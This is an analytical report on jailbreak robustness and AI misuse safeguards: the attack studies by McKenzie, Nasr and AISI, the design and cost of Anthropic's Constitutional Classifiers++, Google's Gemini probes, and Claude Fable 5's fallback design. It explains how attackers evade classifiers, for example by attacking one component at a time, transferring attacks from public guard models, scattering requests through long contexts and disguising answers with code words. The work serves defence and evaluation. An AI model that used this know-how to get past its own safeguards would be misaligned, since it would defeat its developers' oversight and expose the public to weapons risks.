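McKenzie and colleagues mainly recommend hiding which component blocked a request. When they wrote, the interface for Claude Opus 4 showed this, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5 from indirect signs. They found weaknesses in the barriers around both models by attacking one component at a time.

To hide which part of the system blocked a request, a company has to make both the refusals and the response times look alike. It could make the refusals alike by having the protected model write the refusal whenever a classifier flags something. Response times differ because a request that fails at the first check normally comes back sooner than one that fails at the last. McKenzie and colleagues suggest running every request through all the stages even after one has flagged it. This uses computation that an early block would save, but the extra amount is modest if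 flags are rare. If the barrier flags 1% of requests, the system generates about 1% more answers that nobody will read.

Hiding the barrier's decisions may harm honest users more than it hinders attackers. Developers need Anthropic's marker for classifier refusals so that their software can switch models automatically after one, and a user with a harmless question deserves to know why the answer got worse. Everyone would lose this information in order to slow down a few attackers. That might be justified for a barrier against biological weapons, but it isn't for a furniture shop's barrier.

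The transferred attack is harder to prevent because the attacker never needs to learn which component blocked an attempt. The advice is to keep attackers from practising by not releasing guard models, or close relatives of them, as open weights or through a public moderation service. A provider should also make its guards different from any model an attacker could use as a stand-in, by training them on private data or starting from a model that isn't public.

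OpenAI's practice fits this advice badly. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes the monitor that makes the final decision as "similar to gpt-oss-safeguard", which anyone can download. The production monitor has its own training, and the resemblance may be too loose to help an attacker, but it would still be worth measuring how well attacks on the public model transfer to the private one. Most deployers can't follow the advice at all, because they use public guards without modifying them. Fine-tuning a guard on their own data would make their copy at least slightly different from the public version.

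McKenzie and colleagues also favour larger guards, more varied training data and possibly combining several classifiers. Their output classifier checked only finished answers, and they think the transferred attack would have failed against one that checks the answer as it streams.

*The Attacker Moves Second* gives advice mostly for people who test defences. It recommends that they tune their attacks to each defence, and that they not treat a defence as robust until several quite different kinds of attack have failed. It also recommends checking by hand the answers that were graded as successful, in case an attack has only fooled the automatic grader, and recruiting human attackers. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on another.

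Large-scale testing of this kind is expensive, so small companies and academic groups will often skip it. A cheaper first step is to publish the test conditions with the score, so that readers don't mistake a result against a fixed list of attacks for one against an attacker who adapts.

### How long experts need

AISI measures a barrier's strength by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The table draws on AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the talk *State of Jailbreaks* by Xander Davies of AISI, an article by The Decoder on AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6.

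| System | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading system, 2024 or 2025 | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological | More than 7 hours |
| One unnamed model | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Hacking | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

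The first two rows are the best evidence that barriers have improved. The effort needed to break a system rose about fortyfold in six months, and AISI links this kind of progress to new layers of protection, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and better safety training at OpenAI. But the comparison covers only two systems. The testers broke the earlier one with a weakness that was already public, so they spent most of the ten minutes looking up and applying someone else's work, whereas the later one required a new jailbreak.

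AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. So the answers lost less detail than those from the successful attacks in Anthropic's 2025 challenge.

The difficulty of breaking a system's safeguards varies almost as much between kinds of misuse as between systems. In Davies's example, the same model took about thirty times longer to break on biology than on other harms. Companies build some of their monitors for one category of harm, and those monitors do nothing for the rest. A subject is also easier to block if few people have a good reason to ask about it. Hacking is harder to block because security professionals ask many of the same questions as criminals. On OpenAI's own deliberately hard test sets, the monitors for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of high-risk biology content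 and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity content. This difference is in the expected direction, although the two sets may not be equally hard.

A model can look very secure in its system card while people post offensive answers from it on the day of release, because the card and the posts may concern different harms. AISI also found that the model answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak, even in categories that companies do protect.

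More capable models don't necessarily have better barriers. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks from a public competition worked on them, and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so the test scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in attack success). AISI concludes that robustness depends mainly on how much a company invests in its defences.

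FAR.AI's results from July 2026 support this. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, withstood the attacks. Reliably getting such help from Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300 per model.

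GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test, but AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. These results are compatible because AISI had information about the barrier that a real attacker wouldn't have, and OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch. AISI's "within hours" is therefore not an estimate of the time a criminal would need. FAR.AI's result doesn't prove that the barrier is secure either, since OpenAI reports that AISI expects more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks. AISI couldn't verify how well OpenAI's final repair for GPT-5.5 worked.

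OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It measured success by how many hacking tasks the model then completed from start to finish. This is a better measure than a single harmful answer, because a jailbreak that impairs the model is of little use to an attacker. The best jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, which fell to 0% after OpenAI's repairs.

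That last figure is a score against a known attack, so it shows little more than that the repair worked. Meanwhile, people at AISI who had inside knowledge of the barrier were finding universal jailbreaks in hours. Nasr and colleagues' warning about relying on automated attacks seems to apply even to a company with an enormous computing budget.

The balance between attackers and defenders may be changing. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If this work can be automated, hours of expert time will become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to break, and testers will also have to report computing costs and the number of flagged attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, including over longer tasks. That claim is based on the company's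 tests and red-teaming, not on a measurement of attackers' time.

### Can any filter catch everything?

Every barrier that AISI tested eventually failed, but that doesn't prove that every possible barrier must fail. Two theoretical papers argue that filters have limits which better engineering can't remove.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) conclude that judging whether a text is harmful by its meaning is undecidable, so no filter can get it right in every case. They assume that the protected model can follow almost any instruction, including instructions about the form of its answer, and that the user may know things the filter doesn't. Whether a text is harmful then depends on what someone can turn it into. Deciding that resembles predicting what a computer program will do when it runs, which no general procedure can do for every program.

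They also argue that a knowledgeable user could assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. Each piece is harmless on its own, so even a filter that judged each answer perfectly would let them all through. They therefore want developers to treat misuse as a computer security problem, where the usual tools include control over who can access what.

The undecidability result is about the worst case and doesn't show how often a filter will be wrong. No program can decide correctly for all software whether it is malicious, yet antivirus programs stop a lot of malware. The argument about pieces is more worrying in practice, but the user must know which pieces to ask for and how to combine them, and a novice without scientific training often won't. A sufficiently helpful model might explain this, but a filter can catch that explanation. The argument also applies mainly to filters that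 judge one exchange at a time. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring of high-risk users more context across conversations, which should help to connect the pieces if they all come from the same account.

Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, assume that a filter sees only the model's input and output text and has less computation available than the model does. They also make standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that some problems take a certain amount of work and have no shortcut. A prompt can then contain a request that the model has enough computation to recover but the filter doesn't. They prove that for some models, an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter could distinguish from harmless ones. They find similar obstacles to filtering the model's answers. Their philosophical conclusion is that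 a developer can't put the intelligence in one system and the judgment in another.

This assumption about computing power fits real barriers fairly well. A guard as large as the protected model could double the cost of every answer, so companies use smaller ones. McKenzie and colleagues also required every guard in their study to be smaller than the model it protected. AISI mentions a practical version of the same problem, in which a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can interpret an exchange that its weaker monitor can't.

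But the proof shows only that such models and prompts exist, not that the models in use today would reliably do the hidden work or that attackers will find this easier than an ordinary jailbreak. It also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing power as the model or that read its internal activations. OpenAI added activation classifiers to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. When they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Because these classifiers use computation the model has already done, they might detect a request hidden from any low-compute text filter. But the separate check may miss it, and the system would then release the answer.

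Neither paper gives numerical estimates. Both theorems apply equally to a barrier that stops attackers for ten minutes and one that stops them for ten years, since each barrier is imperfect.

### What delay is worth

The obvious reply to the theorems and the broken defences is that a barrier can be useful without being unbreakable. If it turns minutes of work into days, most people will give up, and the rest will make flagged attempts that the company can notice.

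The number of flagged queries depends on the attack. Judging by the settings that McKenzie and colleagues report, their direct attack needed several hundred thousand queries. If a company closes accounts after 50 flags, and an attacker has to make 300,000 queries, half of which are flagged, the attacker would lose 3,000 accounts. That is possible but a much bigger undertaking than renting GPUs, and an alert company would probably notice long before the attack finished.

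The transferred attack triggers far fewer flags, since the attacker does most of the work on their own hardware. It needed at most 40 attempts per question, so someone who wants a single answer might never reach the threshold of 50 flags, while someone who wants thirty answers could need up to 1,200 attempts. Bans therefore work best against long projects and searches that trigger many flags. They offer much less protection when an attacker can practise elsewhere and needs only a few answers from the model.

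Besides banning accounts, OpenAI may send an account for review, limit its access to the most sensitive capabilities or apply stricter blocking.

OpenAI also argues that useful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort grows rapidly for an attacker who needs a separate jailbreak for each turn. At ten minutes per jailbreak, a hundred turns would take almost 17 hours. This is a good argument that narrow jailbreaks are of limited use to attackers, but AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps.

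AISI says the main benefit of delay is an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when malicious users can easily get it. Defenders can use that time to repair software, prepare for outbreaks or pass laws. This seems right, and it holds even if the barrier eventually fails.

The buffer can't last longer than the protected model's lead over poorly protected models. Users can switch off the guards around an open model and cheaply remove its refusal training, so once an open model catches up, the barrier around the stronger product adds little. AISI found in 2026 that leading open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. An attacker who doesn't need the best model may not have to wait at all if someone can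 break a competitor's model for $300.

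## January 2026: Cheaper classifiers that read the whole exchange

A barrier that mainly delays attackers still has to run on every exchange, nearly all of them harmless, so its owner cares a great deal about how much computation it adds. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added an estimated 23.7%. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a redesign called Constitutional Classifiers++, which cut the added computation to about 1%. They also reported that it was harder to break than the old design, though the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for the reduction in computation.

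### What the separate classifiers missed

The 2025 design used an input classifier that read the request and an output classifier that read only the answer. Further attacks by Anthropic's testers revealed two weaknesses. An attacker could spread a harmful request through a long and otherwise harmless context, so that the input classifier did not flag it. An attacker could also obtain an answer that looked harmless on its own, for instance because the request had given ordinary words a second meaning.

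These disguises usually make the answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, using two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with the first attack and to 32.3% with the second. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed most of it. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that an attacker who keeps looking could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

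### Reading the request and the answer together

An exchange classifier first scores the request alone, as an input classifier does. The classifier then rescores the exchange with each new batch of tokens in the answer. The system stores the computation already done on the request, so it doesn't repeat that work for each batch.

Reading the whole exchange helps with both weaknesses. Pieces of a scattered request often become recognisable once the protected model starts putting them together, and code words are easier to detect when the classifier can read the text that defined them. Anthropic's ordinary input classifier worked well when given the answer as well as the request, so Anthropic didn't need a special training method.

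The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the old pair. Both designs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to read requests, but the old design used a smaller model to read answers.

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), gives some outside evidence that the answer matters. The team put about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another model label each answer as harmful or not. About half the prompts came from collections of malicious prompts, but only 509 drew a harmful answer from at least one model, and only 18 drew one from all seven. A classifier that reads only the prompt has no information about which model will answer it or how.

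The team then fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts paired with their answers and tested them with and without the answer. For four of the five, adding the answer raised the share of flags that were correct from 46–49% to 58–64%, and the share of harmful exchanges caught from 59–67% to 72–76%. The fifth, Llama Guard 3, performed best of all when given the answer, though it was almost useless with the prompt alone.

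This test exaggerates the benefit in two ways. All five classifiers were trained with answers, so prompts without answers were unlike their training data, and a classifier trained only on prompts might have done better. Also, many of the "wrong" flags were on malicious prompts that the protected model refused anyway, so blocking them only replaces one refusal with another and hardly harms honest users.

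A classifier may also make little use of the answer it receives. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a paper on an open guard model for streamed answers, points out that in typical training datasets nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A guard can therefore score well by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Tests of an exchange classifier should include cases where only the answer differs.

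Early detection has a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues found that their classifiers reached about 85–95% of their full score using only the first 30% of an answer, which is encouraging for a barrier meant to stop answers early. But a model's opening words often show whether it is refusing or complying, and this is probably much of what the classifiers detected. An answer that starts harmlessly and becomes harmful later wouldn't give them the same clue.

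### What a cascade saves

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, with a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. They built the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller one from an internal model that costs about a third as much to run.

A false alarm from the small classifier only triggers a check by the larger one, so users never notice most false alarms. Anthropic could therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its internal collections. About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier.

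If running the larger classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The small classifier accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, so passing on fewer exchanges would save very little. Halving the share to 5% would lower the total only to 0.38, and it would raise the risk that an attack never reaches the better classifier. To save much more, Anthropic needed a way to check every exchange with less compute.

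The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. Switching to a more efficient classifier accounts for a factor of 3, and the cascade itself accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

The first step of OpenAI's cascade for ChatGPT agent sends anything related to biology to a second check, whereas Anthropic's small classifier looks for signs of an attack. A biology student's ordinary homework question therefore goes to the second check in OpenAI's system but usually shouldn't in Anthropic's. Recognising an attack is harder than recognising a topic, though, so Anthropic's first check can go wrong in more ways.

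### A classifier built on the protected model's own work

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model normally uses them only to choose the next token. A linear probe reuses them, so it needs little extra computation.

Anthropic had tested this in 2025 on requests about biological weapons. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the protected model's computation. They also retrained only the last layer of a copy of the protected model, reusing the original's computation for all the earlier layers. This matched a separate classifier that needed 25% of the protected model's computation, while adding only about 4% in an illustrative calculation.

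How a probe combined its scores across tokens made a big difference. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier, because a few dangerous sentences barely change the average of a long text. A probe that kept a running score and used its highest value did much better. These tests covered only prompts, and the attackers who wrote the hardest ones had been trying to beat other classifiers.

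The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads every layer and gives a score at each token:

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers at token t, W is an equally long list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the activations, adds b, and uses the function σ to convert the result into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

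#### Smoothing the score

One odd token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore average the raw scores, zₜ, over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) · (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅)

Suppose 15 tokens in a row have a raw score of −2 and the next has +8. Taken alone, that last token gives a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average over all 16 is −1.4, which gives about 20%, so the exchange continues. If the text is harmful, the following tokens should also score high and raise the average.

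Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well. The deployed system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 scores.

#### Learning from labels that cover the whole exchange

Training the probe is hard because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must produce a score at every token. For example, two conversations might begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to include instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training labels the paragraph harmful in one example and harmless in the other, so the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of harm, when the right score is close to zero.

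The researchers solved this by changing how much each position counts in the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce:

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weights wₜ add up to 1, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored positions s. The constant τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Anthropic set it to 1.

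In an exchange with three positions scored −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low scores for the opening add almost nothing to the loss, and nearly all of it comes from the third position, where the probe detected the harm. If the exchange is harmless, the same weights put nearly the whole penalty on the false alarm at the third position, as a streaming barrier requires.

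In 2025, Sharma and colleagues dealt with false alarms by gradually training on the highest score so far. Cunningham and colleagues tried that method on the probe, but their new loss worked better. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the attack success rate alone, and using both reduced it most.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier tests, written by human attackers whose work was not in the training data. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It did better than the small text classifier from the cascade and nearly as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

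However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions. Chemists and biologists had the most trouble with Anthropic's earlier classifiers, so using the probe alone to block answers would make that problem worse.

### Combining judges that make different mistakes

Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers by taking weighted averages of their raw scores. The probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, even though it needed more computing power. The researchers chose the best weights using the same attacks they reported results on, which usually makes a method look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so this can't explain much of the gain.

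The likely reason is that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. When the researchers ranked the attacks by each classifier's score, the small text classifier's ranking was closer to the Haiku classifier's than the probe's was. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if their misses were unrelated, but still 10% if they always missed the same attacks. The probe and the Haiku classifier fall somewhere in between.

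Other researchers have found a similar difference. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared Llama Guard with a classifier that reads a Llama model's activations, at thresholds where they flagged 3.0% and 3.7% of harmless prompts, respectively. Llama Guard caught more of the plainly harmful requests (97.4% versus 64.7%), but the activation classifier caught more of the jailbreaks (59.5% versus 28.9%).

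The final version of Anthropic's barrier puts these pieces together. The probe scores every exchange as the answer streams. If its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two raw scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

A strong score from either classifier can outweigh a weak score from the other. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero. If the probe gives 1 and the text classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.8, and the user gets the answer. If the probe gives 3 and the text classifier gives −1, the combined score is 1.2, and the system blocks the exchange.

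The text classifier is used only when the probe flags an exchange. It can correct the probe's false alarms, which should help the scientists, or add evidence that a flagged exchange is harmful. It can't catch an attack that the probe scores very low. Cunningham and colleagues warned about this in their 2025 study, and suspected that attackers might find the first check, which uses less compute, easier to fool.

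Anthropic is more optimistic in its announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, arguing that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. An experiment in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. With full access to a small open model, the researchers optimised an attack against a probe that read one of its layers. The probe then caught 48% of attacks, down from 100%, while a separate text classifier caught 60%, down from 63%.

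The experiment supports combining the two kinds of classifier, because the attack that fooled one hardly affected the other. It gives less support to a cascade in which the probe decides what the text classifier reads. Anthropic's probe is probably harder to attack than the one in the experiment, since it reads every layer and outsiders don't have Claude's weights. Still, an August 2026 result on probes under attack is also evidence against the optimistic view.

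### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had human attackers test each design. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

| System | Compute, with the old design as 100 | Real traffic refused | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
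|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe with text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The compute column is the most convincing. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. On the table's scale, running the newer text classifier on all traffic would take about 50, a third of the original exchange classifier's 150. Running it on 5.5% would take about 2.8, and the probe uses almost no compute, so the reported 3.5 is plausible. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.

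The refusal figures are also good, but less impressive than Anthropic's announcement suggests. The 87% drop it reports compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The newer paper measured the old design's rate at 0.073%, which makes the drop only about 32%. The final system also refused more often than the two designs before it. It would refuse about 500 exchanges in a million, compared with 360 for the cascade of text classifiers.

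These rates come from different periods, so small differences between them may not mean much. Anthropic measured the final system in December 2025 in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the classifiers run on real traffic before the company relies on their decisions. Most users would hardly notice any of the four rates. The choice between the two cascades is mainly whether to accept 140 extra refusals per million exchanges for an eightfold reduction in compute, which is almost certainly worthwhile at Anthropic's scale.

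### How much the attack results prove

The final system's rate in the last column of the table depends on a single vulnerability. It is therefore weak evidence for the steady progress the column seems to show, including the nearly fourfold gain in robustness over the old system.

If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the old one, the attackers should have found about 198,000 × 13/695,000 = 3.7 vulnerabilities. Suppose that they turn up at random at this average rate. The chance of finding one or none is then

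e^(−3.7) × (1 + 3.7) ≈ 0.12

So a barrier with no improvement would produce a result this good about 12% of the time. The evidence that the final system is more robust than the exchange classifier is even weaker. At the exchange classifier's rate, the attackers would have found about 1.8 vulnerabilities on average, with a roughly even chance of finding one or none.

Pooling the three designs that read the whole exchange gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If all the designs were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen a little less than 5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the calculation treats attempts as independent, and one person may make thousands of similar attempts. Reading the request and the answer together probably does help, but the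 data can't show whether adding the probe made the barrier stronger.

The tests also used different models. The separate classifiers protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems protected Opus 4, and the final one protected Sonnet 4.5. The researchers doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, since their earlier work had found that the classifiers largely determined the system's robustness. But if the newer models are better at refusing, some of the improvement comes from the models rather than the classifiers.

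For the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the bounty. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Participants received sample questions with grading criteria and no longer had to use up credits. Some of these changes should have helped the attackers, who knew better what to aim for. Others could have made the newer systems look more robust than they were. Free access may have led to more careless attempts, which would lower the number of vulnerabilities per attempt, and smaller rewards for partial success may have led fewer people to report an attack that worked on six questions. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

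The time an attack took is no more conclusive. Against the separate classifiers, four attacks drew out answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's detail, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. For the final system, the researchers emphasise that the quickest high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest for any other system. But it was also the only one found, and fewer attempts mean fewer chances to find one early by luck.

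The cascade of text classifiers best shows the risk of relying on a bounty programme. No participant in its bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's announcement, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system after about 1,700 hours of attacks. The experience with the cascade suggests that this result depends on how hard those participants tried and how skilled they were.

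### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind published its own work on probes the same month. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with hacking from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They checked only requests, so this is a test of input classifiers.

Gemini accepts very long inputs, and the researchers made test prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens by surrounding short requests with code. Training on such prompts would have cost 22 times as much, so they looked for probes they could train on short prompts that would still work on long ones. The table shows some of the results.

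| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised short attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.63% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

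The probe that averages all tokens fails on long prompts because a 100-token request makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt and has almost no effect on the average. Using the highest running average fixes this but makes false alarms more likely, because the probe has 900,000 chances to raise one in a prompt of that length.

The probe the team selected slides a ten-token window across the prompt, computes a weighted average within each window, and takes the highest window score. It learns the token weights from the training data. This design kept both false alarms and missed attacks low on long prompts. The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe that misses 42.5% of disguised attacks can still score well.

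Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade that lets a request through when the probe's score is very low, flags it when the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the cascade sent about 8% of requests to Gemini, it made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone. They also report a cascade that made fewer errors than Gemini alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is real, but the error bars were wide enough that the improvement in accuracy may be due to chance.

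In Anthropic's system, the probe never blocks an exchange until the text classifier has also checked it. The cascade Google tested lets the probe decide alone when it is very confident. This saves some calls to the larger model, but there is no second check to correct a confident false alarm.

Google has deployed probes against hacking in Gemini, so two major providers have reached a similar design, but they describe its security quite differently. Google's researchers concede that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". For the disguised attacks in the table, a Gemini model rewrote each request once, without adapting it to a particular classifier, and the selected probe still missed more than two fifths of them.

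The two teams may both be right, because harmful requests about hacking are harder to pick out than requests about nerve agents. Anthropic's system also reads the answer, which can reveal what a disguised request was meant to obtain.

Still, Google's results raise the question of whether Anthropic's probe would also fail on very long prompts. In the tests on recorded attacks, Cunningham and colleagues cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length at which Google's simple probes failed. Anthropic trains its probe differently and averages over short windows, so it shouldn't fail in the same way as the probe that averages everything. But the redesign was meant partly to catch harm hidden in a long context, and the 1.4% attack success rate doesn't measure performance on contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

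### A new probe for every model

Anthropic has since extended probes to hacking. According to Cyber Security News, it introduced six cybersecurity probes that measure the model's activations as it writes its answer, alongside Claude Opus 4.6.

A probe works only on the model it was trained for, because each model has different activations. A developer can put a text classifier around a new model immediately, but must train a new probe for it. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, studied how well developers can predict a probe's results before training it. They trained probes with Anthropic's design on 20 open models, using between 32 and a million labelled examples for each.

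They measured error as 1 minus AUROC. With plenty of labels, it fell steadily as the protected model grew:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. For one family of models and the task of recognising false statements, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22, so doubling the model's size reduced the error by about 14%. The same kind of formula, with different constants, fitted five other tasks, including recognising harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Larger models also needed fewer labelled examples. The smallest model in that family, with half a billion parameters, needed 8,200 to achieve half of its possible improvement over guessing, while the largest, with 72 billion, needed 240.

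This helps developers of large models and partly answers the worry that a small guard can't process everything a much larger model can. A probe uses the large model's internal representation of the text, so it tends to improve when the model does. But Wu and Wei used fixed test sets with published jailbreak templates. Their formula predicts how well a probe will separate harmful from harmless text of those kinds, and an attacker trying to fool the probe will write something different.

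## June to August 2026: Claude Fable 5 released behind classifiers

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 behind a probe and a text classifier, arranged in a cascade modelled on the company's January design. Fable belongs to a class of models that Anthropic had kept from the public because it was worried about their skill at hacking. Since April, only a small group of cyber defenders and firms that maintain critical software had been able to use the first model in the class, Claude Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing.

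Anthropic released the new model in two forms, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for the Glasswing partners.

According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. The biggest change was in biology, where Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons on earlier models. It no longer trusted that approach, partly because the new model could do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than AI models built specifically for proteins. The same skill could help someone design a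 dangerous virus, so Anthropic kept Fable from answering most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones.

### Fallback instead of refusal

Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. The company argued that an answer from Opus is a far better experience for users than a refusal from Fable. False positives therefore inconvenienced users less, so Anthropic could accept more of them. It said requests fell back to Opus in less than 5% of sessions on average.

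That average understates how often biologists encountered a fallback. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives measurements from two outside testing firms. Artificial Analysis found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. A virologist who paid for Fable was therefore mostly using Opus, while a historian might never see a fallback.

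Fallback also gives attackers whatever help Opus would give them. The design therefore reduces risk only where Opus is much less capable than Fable. These are some of the results that Anthropic reported in the system card for the underlying model, tested as Mythos 5, and for Opus:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser | 88.4% | 8.8% |
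| Progress towards full exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a flaw that crashes an open-source program | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a system. Falling back to Opus removes most of the model's ability to write exploits for Firefox, but much less of its ability to find flaws.

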